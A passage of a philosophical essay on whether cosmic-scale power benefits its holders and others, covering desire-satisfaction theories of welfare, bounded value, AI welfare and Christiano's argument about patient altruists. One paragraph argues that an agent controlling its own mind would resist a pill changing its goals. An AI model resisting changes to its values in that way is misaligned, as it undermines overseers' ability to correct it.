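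The underlying difficulty is that counting galaxies doesn't measure welfare. We can find out how much A wants its galaxy compared with other things it wants, for instance by asking what risks it would take to get it, and we can learn the same about B from its choices. But this doesn't show whether A's galaxy benefits A as much as one galaxy benefits B, or as much as all 18 billion do. Comparing the two lives requires a common scale, and we assume one whenever we use either measure above. If we measure by share, we assume that complete success would be equally good for both agents, and if we measure by amount, we assume that one galaxy would be.

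Another scale could run from the worst to the best outcome that each agent could physically bring about. Both agents would then get the maximum score, since B has done everything possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) object to a similar scale for comparing moral theories. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On that scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of a moral theory with no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Similarly, the benefit B gets from any one galaxy should not shrink when astronomers discover others.

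Comparing B with itself is much easier. If every galaxy counts separately for B, then B does better with 18 billion than with none, so power is good for it. Claim (c) is still false, because even with absolute power, at least 95% of B's goal is unmet. Whether that makes B's life bad depends on whether unmet goals are bad for the agent or merely fail to be good, and we can't determine that from the size of the universe.

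### Value with a ceiling

So far each galaxy has mattered to B as much as the one before. Many desires are different. Someone who wants to be well read gains a lot from the first hundred books and little from the ten-thousandth. Value is *bounded* when it approaches a ceiling in this way. A simple formula is

V = 1 − exp(−x/k),

where x is the number of galaxies arranged as the agent wants and k determines how quickly further galaxies stop mattering. When x equals k, the value is 0.63, and when x is three times k, it is 0.95. The ceiling is 1. The table applies the formula to one galaxy, to the 18 billion within reach and to all 400 billion.

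| k, in galaxies | One galaxy | 18 billion | 400 billion | Reachable value as a share of the value of all 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 18 billion | almost 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 400 billion | almost 0 | 0.044 | 0.63 | 7% |
| 10 trillion | almost 0 | 0.0018 | 0.039 | 4.6% |

B loses almost nothing by being confined to the affectable universe when k is a billion or less. When k is very large, B never gets near the ceiling, the curve is almost a straight line, and B again gets only about 4.5% of what it wants. So an agent with cosmic interests can be nearly satisfied if its desires level off early enough.

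We can't compare A with B from the ceiling alone. If k is 0.1 for both, they do about equally well, although B has 18 billion times as many galaxies. If A's k is 0.1 and B's is 10 trillion, A is close to its ceiling while B is near zero. But giving both agents a ceiling of 1 already assumes that the best possible life for A is exactly as good as the best possible life for B.

It also matters whether good things elsewhere count towards the ceiling. Suppose that x₀ galaxies are already as B wants them, because aliens happened to share its taste. B's own work then adds

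exp(−x₀/k) × (1 − exp(−x/k)).

If k is 18 billion and the other 382 billion galaxies are already in order, B's work adds only about 0.0000000004, compared with 0.63 if the others were disordered. B's goal is completely met, but its power contributed almost nothing. How well B does could depend mostly on what aliens were doing in places that B can never affect or, in many cases, see.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use boundedness to ask how good the future is overall. On their scale, human extinction with no worthwhile successor has a value of 0, and the best future we could realistically hope for has a value of 1. They call a moral view *fussy* if few of the futures that might happen score above 0.5, and *easygoing* if many do. A view on which value rises in proportion to resources is very fussy. On that view, a splendid civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth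 of the value of the best future. Spreading farther helps only if people also use the resources in close to the best way.

Such a view also recommends alarming gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. Someone who valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity would give it up for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The solar system has one of the about 10²² stars in the affectable universe, so the gamble has a far higher expected value. A ceiling on value would avoid this result if the common-sense utopia already came close to that ceiling.

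They argue that most ceilings do not help. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, everything our descendants do is a tiny addition to a huge total, and the curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. This reasoning works for many curves, but it works for the formula above only if k is much larger than 18 billion. The background x₀ scales all of B's options down by the same factor, so the curve bends just as much over B's 18 billion galaxies as it would in an otherwise empty universe. Their conclusion is still plausible, because if k were small compared with all the good in the universe, the total value would already be close to its ceiling and nothing anyone did could matter much.

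The alternative is to apply the ceiling to the difference our civilisation makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. This can make a common-sense utopia nearly as good as possible, but it can also lead people to choose worse prospects for the universe. Suppose a distant region contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal chances. A steady plan adds 5 units in either case. A risky plan adds 16 if the region contains nothing and destroys 4 if it contains 10. The risky plan is better for the universe, because it gives an even chance of ending with 6 or 16 units, while the steady plan gives an even chance of 5 or 15. But someone who applies the formula to her own contribution, with k = 5, picks the steady plan, because it gets a value of 0.63 and the risky one gets an average of −0.13.

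A ceiling on value also makes it hard to weigh bad things against good ones. If good things have a ceiling and bad things have a separate floor of the same size, a little misery can outweigh a lot of good. With k at one galaxy, 18 billion excellent galaxies contribute 1.00 and one galaxy of misery subtracts 0.63, which leaves 0.37. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that if a utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. If people instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, small amounts of misery hardly matter. But then a future with a million galaxies of horrors, balanced exactly by good ones elsewhere, becomes mostly great with the addition of a utopia around one star. Neither result is easy to accept, though the first seems less strange, since one star system can contain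 billions of people in agony.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But they score every future against the best feasible one, so a future can score one part in 20 billion even if nobody in it has a bad life. They grant that many low-scoring futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. Their argument is a reason for people who want the best possible universe to expect disappointment, but not a reason to think that future lives will be poor.

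### Tom, Eve and a universe that turned out to be small

An agent like B has a stronger interest in large universes than an agent like A, and agents who differ in this way could trade. In 2014, Wei Dai imagined a bet between Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who mainly wants a comfortable life soon. They think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations before it runs down or a far larger number, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

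Eve expects to gain half of $1 million minus half of $100,000, or $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he does not care about money for its own sake. If a dollar does only a thousand times as much good in the large universe, he expects to gain 0.5 × 100,000 × 1,000 = 50 million units of good and to lose 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000. By his own standards, his expected gain is a hundred times his expected loss, and with Dai's numbers the ratio would be far greater.

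Dai was mostly interested in people who are unsure whether Tom or Eve has the right values. Bostrom and Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates who think like Tom would have traded away their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Our universe now appears to be small, so Dai asked whether the person should act as if the trade had happened and stop caring whether most of the reachable galaxies go to waste. He said he still seemed to care about them and was unsure what to conclude.

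A natural objection is that nobody made the bet, and people do not owe money on bets they merely would have accepted. Dai's reply would have to be that a rational person follows the policy she would have chosen before she knew which universe she was in. Some decision theorists accept this principle, but it is controversial, and following it here would mean giving up 18 billion galaxies. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and suggests looking for sources of value beyond what our universe can supply.

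It is also too early to settle the bet. Ord's limits assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has the same density everywhere and at all times. Physicists describe dark energy with a number w, which is −1 if this assumption holds, and measurements put it within about 10% of −1. If w is above −1/3, the expansion does not accelerate, and a traveller could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. It might then be possible to do infinitely many computations. If w is below −1, expansion could tear apart galaxies and even atoms at a definite time, and an agent would have to finish its project before then.

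If people made such trades before they knew the size of the universe, and it turned out to be small, people like Eve would end up controlling it. What Eve wants is well within her reach, so claim (c) would be true of those in control. But they would have gained control because they care little about most of what they control.

### When the total is infinite

An infinite universe creates a problem that Bostrom discussed in *Infinite Ethics*. If there are infinitely many galaxies and a fixed fraction contain happy people, total happiness is already infinite, and adding 18 billion happy galaxies does not change it. If there is also infinite suffering, the total is undefined, because subtracting one infinity from another can give any answer. Someone who wants to make the total as large as possible would have no reason to do anything, a result Bostrom called paralysis.

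Every way of measuring B's success fails. B achieves 18 billion divided by infinity of its goal, which is zero. Putting a ceiling on the value of the whole universe doesn't help, because as x₀ grows without limit, the factor exp(−x₀/k) falls to zero, and so does the value B can add.

One reply is to compare two possible universes place by place. If they are identical except that 18 billion galaxies are full of happy lives in one and empty in the other, the first is better, even though the totals are the same. This method works for any agent that can affect only finitely many places, which includes everyone on the standard model of cosmology. It would not settle what an agent should do if the agent could change infinitely many places, some for better and some for worse. The answer might then depend on the order in which the agent added up the changes. Putting a ceiling on how much an agent's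 own difference can count also avoids the paralysis, but it brings back the choice between the steady plan and the risky one.

The problem is also limited to agents who want the universe's total value to increase. A woman who pulls a child out of a river adds nothing to an infinite total, but she achieves her goal because she wanted the child to live. Her case is a reason to doubt that we should judge the universe by adding up all its value. If that rule implies that the rescue made the universe no better, most people will sooner doubt the rule than accept what it implies.

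### Being insignificant and living badly

People sometimes feel that their lives are pointless because the universe is so large. B might feel this more strongly, since it has tried to fill the universe and has filled less than a twentieth of the observable part. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Absurd* (1971) that if our lives are absurd, they would be just as absurd if we filled the universe. He also argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that happens in a million years matters now. It therefore doesn't matter now that today's actions will have stopped mattering by then.

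Guy Kahane, in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014), treats something as significant when it has a lot of value, good or bad, relative to everything else in view. Empty space has no value, so its size does not make us less significant. However small we are, we have enormous cosmic significance if humans are the only valuable things that exist, but very little if billions of worlds are full of people like us.

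How well someone's life goes is separate from how significant they are. If astronomers discovered ten billion inhabited planets tomorrow, a woman with close friends and work she loves would become far less significant on Kahane's account, but her life would be no worse. Someone can also be very significant and very badly off. If the only conscious being in the universe were in constant pain, its pain would be the most important fact there was.

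The two are connected only for someone who wants to be significant. On the desire-satisfaction theory, such a person would be worse off if the universe turned out to be crowded. Hedonists would say she was worse off only if the news upset her. Her desire also covers the whole universe, because whether it is satisfied depends on how much value there is everywhere else. She could not satisfy it by ruling everything within 16.5 billion light years. Nor could she confirm that it was satisfied by searching the sky and finding no one, since on Ord's figures there may be regions that none of our descendants will ever be able to observe.

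## Whether successes an agent never sees make its life better

A woman who wants to be the most significant being in the universe could get her wish without finding out. Whether this would do her any good bears on claim (a), that getting what one wants makes one's life good. The question matters most for controllers with distant goals, because the farther away a goal is, the less they can learn about whether they achieved it.

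### Parfit's stranger and the scope problem

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. The question is whether the recovery makes Parfit's life better. In Shelly Kagan's more extreme example, someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it happens to be prime.

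On an *unrestricted* desire-satisfaction theory, both lives have gone better. A desire is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, even if the person never finds out and feels no satisfaction. The theory puts no limit on what the desire may be about. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, and the stranger did, so Parfit benefits.

Most philosophers find this hard to believe. The recovery is good for the stranger, but it changes nothing that Parfit does, feels or undergoes. People's desires extend to far more of the world than their welfare seems to, which philosophers call the *scope problem*. The theory may also rule out self-sacrifice. If a father dies so that his children will prosper, and he wants their prosperity more than his own life, he gets what he most wants. The theory seems to imply that he did what was best for himself.

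Philosophers could avoid the scope problem by counting only experiences, but they would lose the main attraction of the desire theory. Thomas Nagel described a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they actually despise him and are pretending. Many people think his life would be better if the love were real, even if it felt the same, and many would refuse to enter an experience machine for a similar reason. A good answer to the scope problem has to explain why his family's love matters to the businessman's welfare if the number of atoms doesn't matter to anyone's.

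Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. But Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, points out that Parfit could have wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire is about his own life, and its success seems just as irrelevant. Mark Overvold's more exact test counts a desire only if the person must exist at the time for it to come true. This excludes a fan's desire for her team to win the championship, since the team could win without her. But it includes a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars, as von Kriegstein (2018) notes in *Scales for Scope*.

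### Accepting that unseen success counts

Lukas accepts that a success can make a person's life better even if she never learns of it, a conclusion others find absurd. On his theory, each success is good for a person in proportion to how intensely she wants it, each failure is bad in the same proportion, and the value of her life is the sum. If Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover has an intensity of 2, the recovery adds 2 to the value of Parfit's life and the stranger's death would subtract 2, whether or not Parfit hears what happened.

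Kagan denied that successes a person never sees can benefit her. He thought that a benefit must change her body or mind, because a person is nothing more than her body and mind. Lukas replies that a person is different from her life. An exact physical duplicate of a woman, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have a body like hers but not her children, job or home. A full biography would include what she wanted and whether it happened. If she wanted the universe to contain a certain number of atoms, one extra atom could therefore change her life without changing her. This reply shows that unseen success could make her life better, but not that it does, because a full biography would also include facts that are neither good nor bad for her, such as her house number.

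An example from Joel Feinberg gives Lukas better support. Judy spends thirty years building an institution, partly for the good it does and partly for her own glory. A month before her death it collapses, along with her reputation, but her friends hide the news from her. Many people would say her life went worse than she realised.

Lukas argues that Parfit's desire seems so irrelevant because people have an enormous number of desires, and most of them, including the strongest, concern their own lives. One mild wish about a stranger counts for so little in comparison that people mistake a tiny benefit for none. This explanation works only if desires about remote things are few and weak. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, supposes that Parfit likes meeting strangers, forms a strong desire about each one, and never sees them again, but everything he wanted for them happens. Lukas has to conclude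 that Parfit benefits a great deal, which is much harder to believe.

Yu keeps the unrestricted theory but adds that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it, a desire the example leaves out. Suppose Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover has a strength of 5 and his desire to know about it has a strength of 3. If the stranger recovers, Parfit gains 5 + 3 = 8 if he hears of it, but only 5 − 3 = 2 if he never does. On this view, unseen success looks worthless because ignorance cancels much of its value.

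But ignorance lowers welfare by the same amount when the desire is not satisfied. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, imagines duplicates of Parfit in two universes, both of whom want the number of atoms to be prime. It is prime in only one universe, and neither man ever finds out. With Yu's numbers, the man whose desire is satisfied has 5 − 3 = 2 and the other has −5 − 3 = −8. The gap is 10 however much they want to know, so the hidden desire cannot explain why the two men seem equally well off. Yu also concedes that someone could care far more about whether people flourish centuries from now than about learning whether they do. Such a person would benefit greatly from events after her death.

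### Requiring the agent to know

Forrester concludes that people benefit from getting what they want only while they want it, have it and are aware of both. By awareness he means conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess is not enough. One of his examples is a writer under a repressive regime who wants nothing more than to see his manuscript in print. A friend smuggles it abroad and publishes it, but the writer never finds out. In another version he does find out, but only after the regime has brainwashed him into no longer caring. Forrester thinks the writer benefits in neither case.

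This view explains why Parfit would seem to gain something if he met the stranger again, healthy, on another train. It also gives people a reason to find out how things turned out. Suppose someone offers a woman a dollar to forget that all her desires have come true. If knowledge makes no difference to her welfare, she should take the dollar. Yu can answer that she wants to know, but that answer doesn't work for every creature. Forrester describes a dog that wants its owner to be home. She is, but she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot want to know where she is, yet it seems no better off until it finds her.

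The requirement is harder to accept when a desire concerns the person's own life. Yu imagines two versions of Nagel's businessman. Both suspend judgement about whether their families love them, but only the first man's family does. On Forrester's view, the love doesn't benefit him, since he isn't aware of it. But most people would rather be him than the second man. His case and the case of the atoms both involve ignorance, so ignorance alone can't explain why we judge them differently.

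Another proposal is that a person benefits when she believes she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is, and is harmed when she believes she isn't. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) relies on this theory, which Heathwood first set out in 2006, to handle remote desires. Parfit has no belief about the stranger's recovery, so it does not benefit him. However, the theory also implies that the deceived businessman's life goes as well as that of a man with a loving family. Forrester adds that people could improve their lives by fooling themselves, which would often be easier than achieving their goals.

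An agent with interests in distant galaxies would find it especially hard to be aware of its successes. It would see a galaxy billions of light years away only as the galaxy was billions of years ago. Even with a perfect telescope, the agent could only infer that the galaxy is now as it wants.

### How committed the agent is, and for whose sake it wants things

Von Kriegstein thinks that desires count towards welfare to different degrees, rather than either counting or not, and he puts Parfit's desire at zero. If what a person wants happens without her believing that it has, she benefits in proportion to her commitment, meaning how much she does or resolves to do to bring it about. If she correctly believes that it has happened, she benefits in proportion to how pleasant she finds it.

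He illustrates the scale with variations on Parfit's case. If Parfit never thinks of the stranger again, the recovery does not benefit him. It benefits him a little if he reads about it in the newspaper and is mildly pleased, or if he secretly gave some money towards the treatment and never learns the result. It benefits him more if he founded a research institute to find the cure and devoted most of his time to it, even if he never hears that it worked. It benefits him most if he did all this and is elated by the news. Von Kriegstein uses these scales because he thinks people's projects and feelings reveal what is central to them.

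This explains why Judy's case seems so different from the case of the atoms, which nobody can do anything about. But commitment is an imperfect measure of what matters to people, because it depends on what they are able to do. Suppose a woman's best friend has an incurable disease. She can do nothing about it, so she has no commitment to her friend's recovery, though she has some to her plan to buy new jeans next week. Von Kriegstein replies that her sorrow over the illness also counts, and that it far outweighs the jeans. But suppose the friend moves abroad and unexpectedly recovers, and the woman never finds out. On this view, the recovery is worth no more to her than a stranger's, only because she could do nothing to help.

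Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, looks instead at whom a desire is for. Philosophers usually describe a desire by three things: the agent A who has it, the state of affairs x that she wants, and the strength s of the desire. Barrett adds a *target* t, the person or thing for whose sake she wants it, so a desire has the form

D(A, x, s, t).

His evidence is that two desires can match in the first three respects and still differ. A father may want his daughter to win a prestigious award for her sake, or he may want it for his own. In both cases the same man wants the same thing equally strongly, but his daughter could reasonably resent only the second desire.

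Barrett then proposes that x is good for A to the extent that A desires x for A's own sake. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit. The father who dies for his children makes a real sacrifice if he acts for their sake. On this view, other people's good fortune can still benefit someone. A mother who begs her son to wear a helmet "for me" wants him to be safe partly for her own sake, so his safety is good for her too.

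This account may be circular, because wanting something for someone's sake may just mean wanting it because it would be good for them. In that case, Barrett has explained welfare in terms of welfare. He answers with the example of a parent whose grown-up son lives a debauched and very enjoyable life. The parent wants him to become virtuous, for the son's own sake, while admitting that virtue would lower his welfare. The example is convincing about what people want for others, but it is less clear what it would mean to want the number of atoms to be prime for one's own sake without expecting to gain from it. Barrett says that such a desire would be as pointless as wanting exactly 92 friends, and that desire theorists need some way of dealing with pointless desires anyway. He also leaves open whether people must know about their successes to benefit from them, so someone could combine his view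 with Forrester's.

### An agent that will never hear from its galaxies

Agent B, which wants the galaxies arranged like a garden, is a harder test than Parfit's case because its remote desire is strong. Suppose B has sent out ships too far for any signal to return. It can never learn whether they succeed, and it has no opinion about whether they do. Its desire for those galaxies to be gardens has a strength of 100. B is conscious and also has ordinary desires at home, which it wants to satisfy for its own sake. It knows how those have turned out, and they leave it 30 points ahead on every view.

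The table shows how B's life goes if the distant galaxies become gardens and if they do not. The row for Yu adds a desire to know, with a strength of 20. Lukas would also count this desire if B had it. The row for von Kriegstein assumes that B's commitment to its project is worth 100.

| View | The galaxies are gardens | The galaxies are not gardens | Does unseen failure make B's life bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
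| Lukas | 30 + 100 = 130 | 30 − 100 = −70 | Yes |
| Yu | 30 + 100 − 20 = 110 | 30 − 100 − 20 = −90 | Yes |
| Forrester | 30 | 30 | No, if harm also requires awareness |
| Heathwood, using his 2006 theory | 30 | 30 | No, but believing that it had failed could |
| Von Kriegstein | 30 + 100 = 130 | 30 | No, if only felt displeasure counts as harm |
| Barrett, if B wants the gardens for its own sake | 30 + 100 = 130 | 30 − 100 = −70 | Yes, unless B has to know |
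| Barrett, if B wants them for the settlers' sake or for nobody's | 30 | 30 | No |

Forrester states his requirement as a condition on benefit, so someone could accept it and still hold that unseen failures do harm. Von Kriegstein warns that a theory of what is bad for people does not follow straightforwardly from a theory of what is good for them. He suggests only that displeasure is bad, and B cannot feel displeasure at a failure it never learns about, although it might suffer from not knowing.

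Unseen failure makes B's life bad only on the views of Lukas and Yu, and on Barrett's view if B wants the gardens for its own sake. Even on those views, B's remote desire has to outweigh its ordinary desires. If those put it 200 points ahead, total failure would still leave it with 100 under Lukas's theory. Frustrated desires also have to be bad in themselves, since B would otherwise keep its 30 points on every view.

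B is a hard case for Lukas, who explained our reaction to Parfit's case by saying that remote desires are usually few and weak. B cares about the galaxies more than anything else, so Lukas has to say that B has a terrible life because of events that nobody near it could ever detect, even if it is enjoying a pleasant life at home. He can point to Judy, whose life also seemed to go well from the inside, but she lost an institution she had worked on every day and a reputation among people she knew. B's case would be more like hers if it had spent a million years designing the gardens, and it would then be easier to believe that failure was bad for it. If B had sent one ship and forgotten about it, the case would be closer to Parfit's.

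These views also limit how much power can benefit its holder. If Forrester is right, controllers gain nothing from achievements they do not live to see, so most of a cosmic project might do them no good even if it succeeded completely. If Barrett is right, they gain nothing from what they do purely for others. Either way, their power could still be very good for whoever lives in the gardens.

### Artificial agents

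B could be a machine that feels nothing. Heathwood's 2019 paper bears on this possibility because he thinks people use "desire" in two senses. In the *behavioural* sense, someone wants whatever she is disposed to try to bring about. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, she wants what appeals to her. If two friends both crave the last slice of pizza and one gives it up out of duty, she does what she wants in the behavioural sense, but in the genuine-attraction sense she wants the pizza. Heathwood thinks only genuine attraction counts towards welfare, which explains how giving up the slice can be a sacrifice.

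This distinction does not by itself solve the scope problem, since Parfit may be genuinely attracted to the idea of the stranger's recovery. It matters more for agents that have only behavioural desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't enjoy the sound or see any point in it. Heathwood compares him to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A being that pursued victory as Deep Blue does would not enjoy winning or mind losing, and Heathwood concludes that neither would be good or bad for it. At most, winning would be good for it in the sense that an oil change is good for a car, a sense he thinks has no moral importance. If he is right, an unconscious B could succeed or fail at turning billions of galaxies into gardens without its life going well or badly.

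Forrester reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He allows that advanced computers might know things and perhaps have desires. But without consciousness they would not be *aware* of anything, so they could not meet his condition for benefiting.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and the ability to make and carry out plans. They argue that such programs plausibly have beliefs and desires, and can therefore have welfare even if they are not conscious. In a 2026 reply, Walter Veit maintains that welfare requires consciousness.

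Unrestricted desire theorists will find it hard to agree with Veit. They say that Parfit benefits from a recovery that never affects his consciousness, so they need to explain why he has to be conscious at all. They could answer that a being needs consciousness to have desires, but not to benefit each time one is satisfied. This answer is consistent, but it depends on a claim about desire that many philosophers reject.

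A more careful desire theory may not settle the matter either. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen argues that earlier writers relied on too simple a version of the theory when they concluded that unconscious beings could have welfare. Yet he thinks there are good reasons to accept their conclusion about some such beings even on more sophisticated versions. His argument assumes that fulfilled desires are good for those who have them, which a hedonist would deny, and that any being that can receive such goods has a welfare.

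Much then depends on what genuine attraction is. Heathwood describes it partly by how it feels, which would rule out an unconscious machine. But attraction also directs attention, shapes what people learn and makes them return to what they like. If those effects were enough, a machine might be attracted to gardens without feeling anything. We can't tell from B's behaviour whether it is genuinely attracted to gardens, since an agent with only behavioural desires might plant the same ones.

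### Wanting something and benefiting from it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes what an agent wants from what is good for it. The distinction is easy to miss in humans, because they nearly always want to be comfortable, healthy and loved. An artificial agent might want only that the galaxies become gardens, and have no interest in its own welfare. Fulfilling that desire might not improve the agent's life, and it might benefit only from something it does not want.

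The difference is clearest when an agent can change its own desires. Yu discusses a case from Dale Dorsey about Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which we assume she would pass, or take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. The desire theory seems to imply that these options are equally good for her. Yu replies that Faith probably also wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, and that the pill would frustrate this desire. But he accepts that changing a desire can sometimes benefit a person. For example, a man who badly wants to be taller but can't be would be better off wanting to be the height he is.

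Suppose B's ships have failed, and someone offers it a pill. The pill would make B want the distant galaxies to be however they happen to be, as strongly as it now wants gardens. On Lukas's theory, welfare consists in a match between desires and the world, so the pill would benefit B from then on, even if B never learned what the galaxies were like. If B wanted to stay the same, that desire would reduce the benefit but might not outweigh it.

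B would probably refuse the pill, because it wants gardens and the pill would not plant any. An agent that also controlled its own mind would have good reason to protect this desire, since if it stopped caring about gardens, it would stop building them. It could pursue something for billions of years that would never make its life better, without making any mistake about how to get what it wants.

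Concern for one's own welfare can extend just as far. Lukas imagines a man who enslaves everyone on Earth solely to improve his own life. He knows he has succeeded, he wanted it for his own sake, and he may enjoy every day of it. None of these answers to the scope problem gives us a reason to deny that his life is good for him, however bad it is for everyone else.

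## Whether those in control will make the future good for others

Lukas's slave-owner may have a good life, but nobody else on his Earth shares in it. Claim (d), that others will share in the benefit, is true only if the controllers care about other people or if selfish controllers happen to benefit them. Optimists have tried to show that one of these conditions is likely to hold.

### Christiano's argument from patience

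In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI safety, gave a reason to expect altruistic controllers. He was interested in the very long run, because he expected most of the people who ever live to live far from now. His argument has three premises:

1. In the long run, influence passes to those who care most about the long run.
2. What people want for the distant future is mostly altruistic, and they do not disagree about it too much.
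3. If people with these values have enough influence, the future will be good.

Christiano thought that natural selection rewards patience, though many people assume it rewards selfishness. He argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they plan to do with them. Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts for the same reason. Suppose everyone earns 4% a year on their wealth, but patient families spend 1% of it each year and impatient families spend 3%. If the patient families start with a hundredth of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 234 years. Patient people may also have more children, or give up political victories today to shape the government of the next century.

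History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offered two explanations. Animals, including humans, seldom choose what to do by reasoning backwards from a distant goal, so evolution gave them drives to eat and reproduce instead. People also can't reliably pass on their values. Someone can leave a fortune to a foundation, but the foundation has to hire staff, and over time their values replace the founder's. Machines might have neither limitation if their designers could make them plan far ahead and keep the same aims.

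He admitted that his evidence for the second premise was thin. He observed that most selfish desires are about the near future, and he thought that without those, people's preferences are close to the moral views they already profess. He based this largely on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. He guessed that a bargain among everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than getting his own way entirely, but probably not a thousand times worse.

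Christiano also explained why he would not rely on self-interest. Selfish people try to improve their own lives, but they have little reason to create large populations or to ensure that new people can be happy. They might fill the world with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival and enjoy nothing. Self-interest would not correct this later, because a mind that wants only to survive does not want to become happier. Selfish people could be counted on to create happy minds only if some law of nature made all productive minds happy, which he found implausible. He therefore suspected that altruists would produce most of the good in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

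In the comments, Wei Dai asked about Christiano's unstated assumptions. People would have to build long-sighted agents with stable values before evolution had gone much further, and while people still had altruistic values to give them. The agents would then have to survive among competitors with unstable values. Dai doubted that they could, because many AI researchers preferred designs made of loosely connected rules of thumb, and an agent with fixed values might be too inefficient to compete with these unless it was already a singleton.

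Christiano answered that a competitor that cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This is a large exception, since an impatient group with a new weapon might do that. He agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would handle this problem above 50% but below 90%.

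### Altruists, fanatics and everyone else

In 2024 a critic of Christiano's argument examined it with the *replicator equation*, which game theorists use to follow competing types in a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of people who belong to group i, and fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, by having children or winning converts. f̄ is the average of these rates, weighted by each group's share. The left side is how fast the group's share is changing. A group's share rises if it spreads faster than average and falls if it spreads more slowly, and the change is proportional to the share it already has.

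Suppose there are only two groups, altruists who care about the long run and people who care about the short run. The altruists start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.1 a year, against 1 for everyone else. Their odds, meaning their share divided by everyone else's, begin at 1 to 99, and after t years the equation has multiplied those odds by e^(0.1t). A share of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which are 99/19 ≈ 5.2 times higher. The altruists therefore need

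t = ln(99/19) / 0.1 ≈ 16.5 years.

The critic gives 7 years, but according to the equation, the altruists would be at only 2% by then. The mistake does not change the long-run result that even a tiny advantage, if it lasts, eventually brings them close to 100%.

The result changes when some of the people who care about the distant future want terrible things for it. The critic calls them fanatics and mentions Nazis and Maoists. Suppose that altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, one group of fanatics starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, and the remaining 98.8% spread at 1. Solving the equation gives these shares:

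| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.005% |

The altruists' share grows at first because nearly everyone around them spreads more slowly. It peaks at about 20%, when the fanatics have grown enough to raise the average rate to 1.5, and then declines. The altruists start with five times as many members as the fanatics, but this only delays their decline.

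Fanatics would need to keep their advantage for a long time, which the critic admits is implausible. Fanatical movements often grow quickly in a crisis and then collapse. In the critic's example, altruists start with 5% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each spreads at 0.8 the rest of the time. At every moment some fanatical group is growing faster than the altruists. But each fanatical group's average rate is (2 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 0.92, so after one round of turns the altruists have about 95% of the population.

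We have to supply the rates in the equation, so it can't show which of these examples is more realistic. Altruism may appeal to more people in peaceful times, while fear and a need to belong help fanatics recruit. A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Altruists may gain influence by cooperating, and fanatics may gain it by seizing power and silencing their opponents. People who worry about the distant future also have reasons to hesitate before acting drastically, since they could be wrong about the effects or about what is valuable. People with short-term aims may hesitate less, and some of their decisions have lasting effects. The critic's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

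The critic concludes that we have no principled way to say how likely a good future is, which seems right as far as numerical probabilities go. The fanatics also show a gap between Christiano's first two premises, because even if selection rewards patience, a patient person may want a thousand-year empire. Christiano inferred from what people want now that long-term values are altruistic. But selection has not yet had time to change what people want, and a small group whose values he ignored could grow the fastest.

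### What technology has done to farmed animals

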